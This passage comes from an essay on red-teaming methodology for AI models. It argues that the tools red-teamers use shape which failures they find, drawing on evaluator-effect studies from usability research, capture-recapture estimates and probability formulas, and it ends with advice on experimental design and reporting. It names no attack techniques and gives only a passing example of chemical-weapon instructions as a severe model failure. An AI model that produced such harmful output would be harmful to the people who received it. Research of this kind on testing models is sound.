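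An organiser therefore needs at least two randomly chosen groups per tool, with equal numbers of people and attempts. If groups with the same tool share 60% of their failures and groups with different tools share only 22%, the tools are clearly leading people to different failures. If the same-tool figure is 25% instead, there is little sign of a tool effect. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the organiser can randomly reassign the tool labels among participants in the data thousands of times and count how often a gap at least that large appears.

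The same comparison shows whether a second tool is worth adding. In the chance example, a second group with tool A would have brought the total to 96 failures, more than the 90 found by using both tools. If the two groups with tool A had instead shared 45 of the 60 failures each found, their total would have been only 75, and adding tool B would have been the better choice.

### The evaluator effect in usability testing

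Usability researchers have studied this kind of disagreement since the 1990s. Evaluators look for problems that make a product hard to use, often by watching people try it. Different evaluators find different problems, a pattern called the *evaluator effect*. Researchers usually measure it with *any-two agreement*. For each pair of evaluators, they divide the number of problems both found by the number at least one found, then average the results over all pairs.

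Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies in which several people evaluated the same system by the same method. The average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Novices and experts both disagreed, on simple and complex systems, and about both cosmetic and severe problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the disagreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem, all of which are also common in red-teaming instructions.

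Evaluators agree more when they watch exactly the same sessions. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports median agreement of 27% across 33 published and unpublished results, and 59% across those in which everyone watched the same people. A follow-up by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, *Is What You See What You Get?*, reports 17% for studies with few controls and lowers the figure for shared sessions to 48% after adding two more results. However, the 59% seems to be a median and the 48% a mean. Judging by the published values, the new median would be only about 40%.

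Usability evaluators who watch the same recording differ only in what they notice and report (*r*), while those who also choose their own tasks and participants differ in what they look for (*a*) as well. Red-teamers write their own attacks, so two people with identical tools may agree as little as evaluators who choose their own tasks and participants. Whole groups should agree more than individuals, since a group covers more of what there is to find. An organiser can't work out the baseline for red-teaming from usability figures, but they are a good reason not to assume it is anywhere near 100%.

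Sauro and colleagues also ran a small study that shows how much agreement depends on matching. Four evaluators watched 16 recordings of people booking a flight and reported 119 issues. The researchers merged duplicates and matched similar issues, which left 61, and then removed 23 that weren't really problems. Average agreement on the remaining 38 was 41%, but it would have been about 36% had they kept the 23.

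Such data can also show roughly how many problems everyone missed. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, gives this estimate:

**estimated total ≈ number found + Q₁² / (2Q₂)**

Here *Q₁* is the number of problems found by exactly one evaluator and *Q₂* is the number found by exactly two. In the flight study these were 18 and seven, so the estimate is 38 + 18²/14, or about 61. With only four evaluators, the full formula multiplies the added term by three quarters, which lowers the total to about 55. The method estimates a minimum because some problems are harder to find than others. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that similar estimates were too low and not accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A red-team organiser could treat each red-teamer as an evaluator and calculate a separate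 estimate for each tool.

### Whether serious failures surface anyway

A reasonable reply is that disagreement mostly concerns minor failures, and that people will find the severe or common ones with any tool if they try for long enough. Usability research partly supports this. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), the four evaluators had only 20% of the 93 problems in common, but 41% of the severe ones. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine professionals watched the same moderated sessions. On average, each reported 33% of all the problems the group found and 50% of the serious ones.

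The gap between 33% and 50% is probably too large, because Hertzum and colleagues counted a problem as serious if at least one person rated it that way. A problem that nine people report has nine chances to get such a rating instead of one, so the serious group would contain more of the widely reported problems even if people rated them at random. People also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several people reported in those sessions, 24% were critical according to one person and minor according to another.

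The argument can be made precise with the five factors. If attempts are independent, the chance that *N* of them produce at least one recorded failure of type *k* is:

**1 − (1 − a × p × r × j)ᴺ**

As long as none of the four factors is zero, this chance approaches 100% as *N* grows, so the reply is correct in principle. But the tool greatly affects how long it takes. In the earlier example of medical errors, Design B, which assigned 20% of attempts to medicine and gave people a checklist, would need about 116 attempts for a 95% chance of recording at least one medical error. Design A, where only 2% of attempts happened to concern medicine, would need about 1,870. Both figures are probably too low, because people repeat their own habits and so real attempts aren't independent.

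If any factor is zero, more effort doesn't help. A factor is zero when nobody thinks of a topic or the rules forbid it (*a*), when a failure needs a longer conversation than the tool allows (*p*), when nobody in the crowd can recognise a wrong answer (*r*), or when the judge has no category for the harm (*j*). Severe failures can be missed for the same reasons. For example, instructions for making a chemical weapon may be a model's most serious failure and also the one the fewest red-teamers could recognise.

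More people won't necessarily help either, if they all do the same things. Human Factors International's *Death. Taxes. How-many-users* (2007) describes a reanalysis of tests of one website by nine professional teams. Teams that gave their participants more tasks found more problems, but teams with more participants did not, and each team found only 7% to 43% of the known problems. This is a correlation among nine teams, but it fits the formula, since a new task can raise *a* from zero, which another participant doing the same task usually can't do. Even 15 or more teams don't seem to find all the problems. According to Creative Bloq's *Usability testing myths*, about 60% of the problems in usability exercises of that size were each found by only one team.

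The reply also applies only to the list of failures, and rates don't converge in the same way. Even after people using each design have found a medical error, those using Design B will still record 16 times as many per thousand attempts as those using Design A. The lists will eventually match, but that doesn't help an organiser who wants to say how often a model fails, or which of two models fails more.

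### Using more than one tool and saying so

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof, which shows that a failure is possible without measuring how often it happens. An exercise with that aim doesn't need a crossed experiment. The organiser can choose tools that encourage different approaches, such as assigned topics for some people and an open-ended goal for others, and combine the lists of failures they find.

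An organiser who wants rates as well should assign people to the tools at random and report the rate for each tool separately, since a pooled rate would depend on how many attempts came from each. To follow a model over time, it would make sense to keep one tool unchanged for part of every exercise and use the remainder to experiment.

Readers can check for a tool effect only if the organiser discloses what people used. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that organisations published very different details about their exercises, largely because they had no standard procedures or requirements for reporting. Besides the instructions, a useful report would give the version of the tool used for each attempt, the number of people who used each version, the number of attempts on each topic, and the overlap in failures found by groups that used the same version. Most of this is already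 in the logs. Measuring the overlap would take extra work, because someone has to decide which failures are the same, but without it readers can't tell whether the results of two exercises differ more than they would if the same exercise were run twice.
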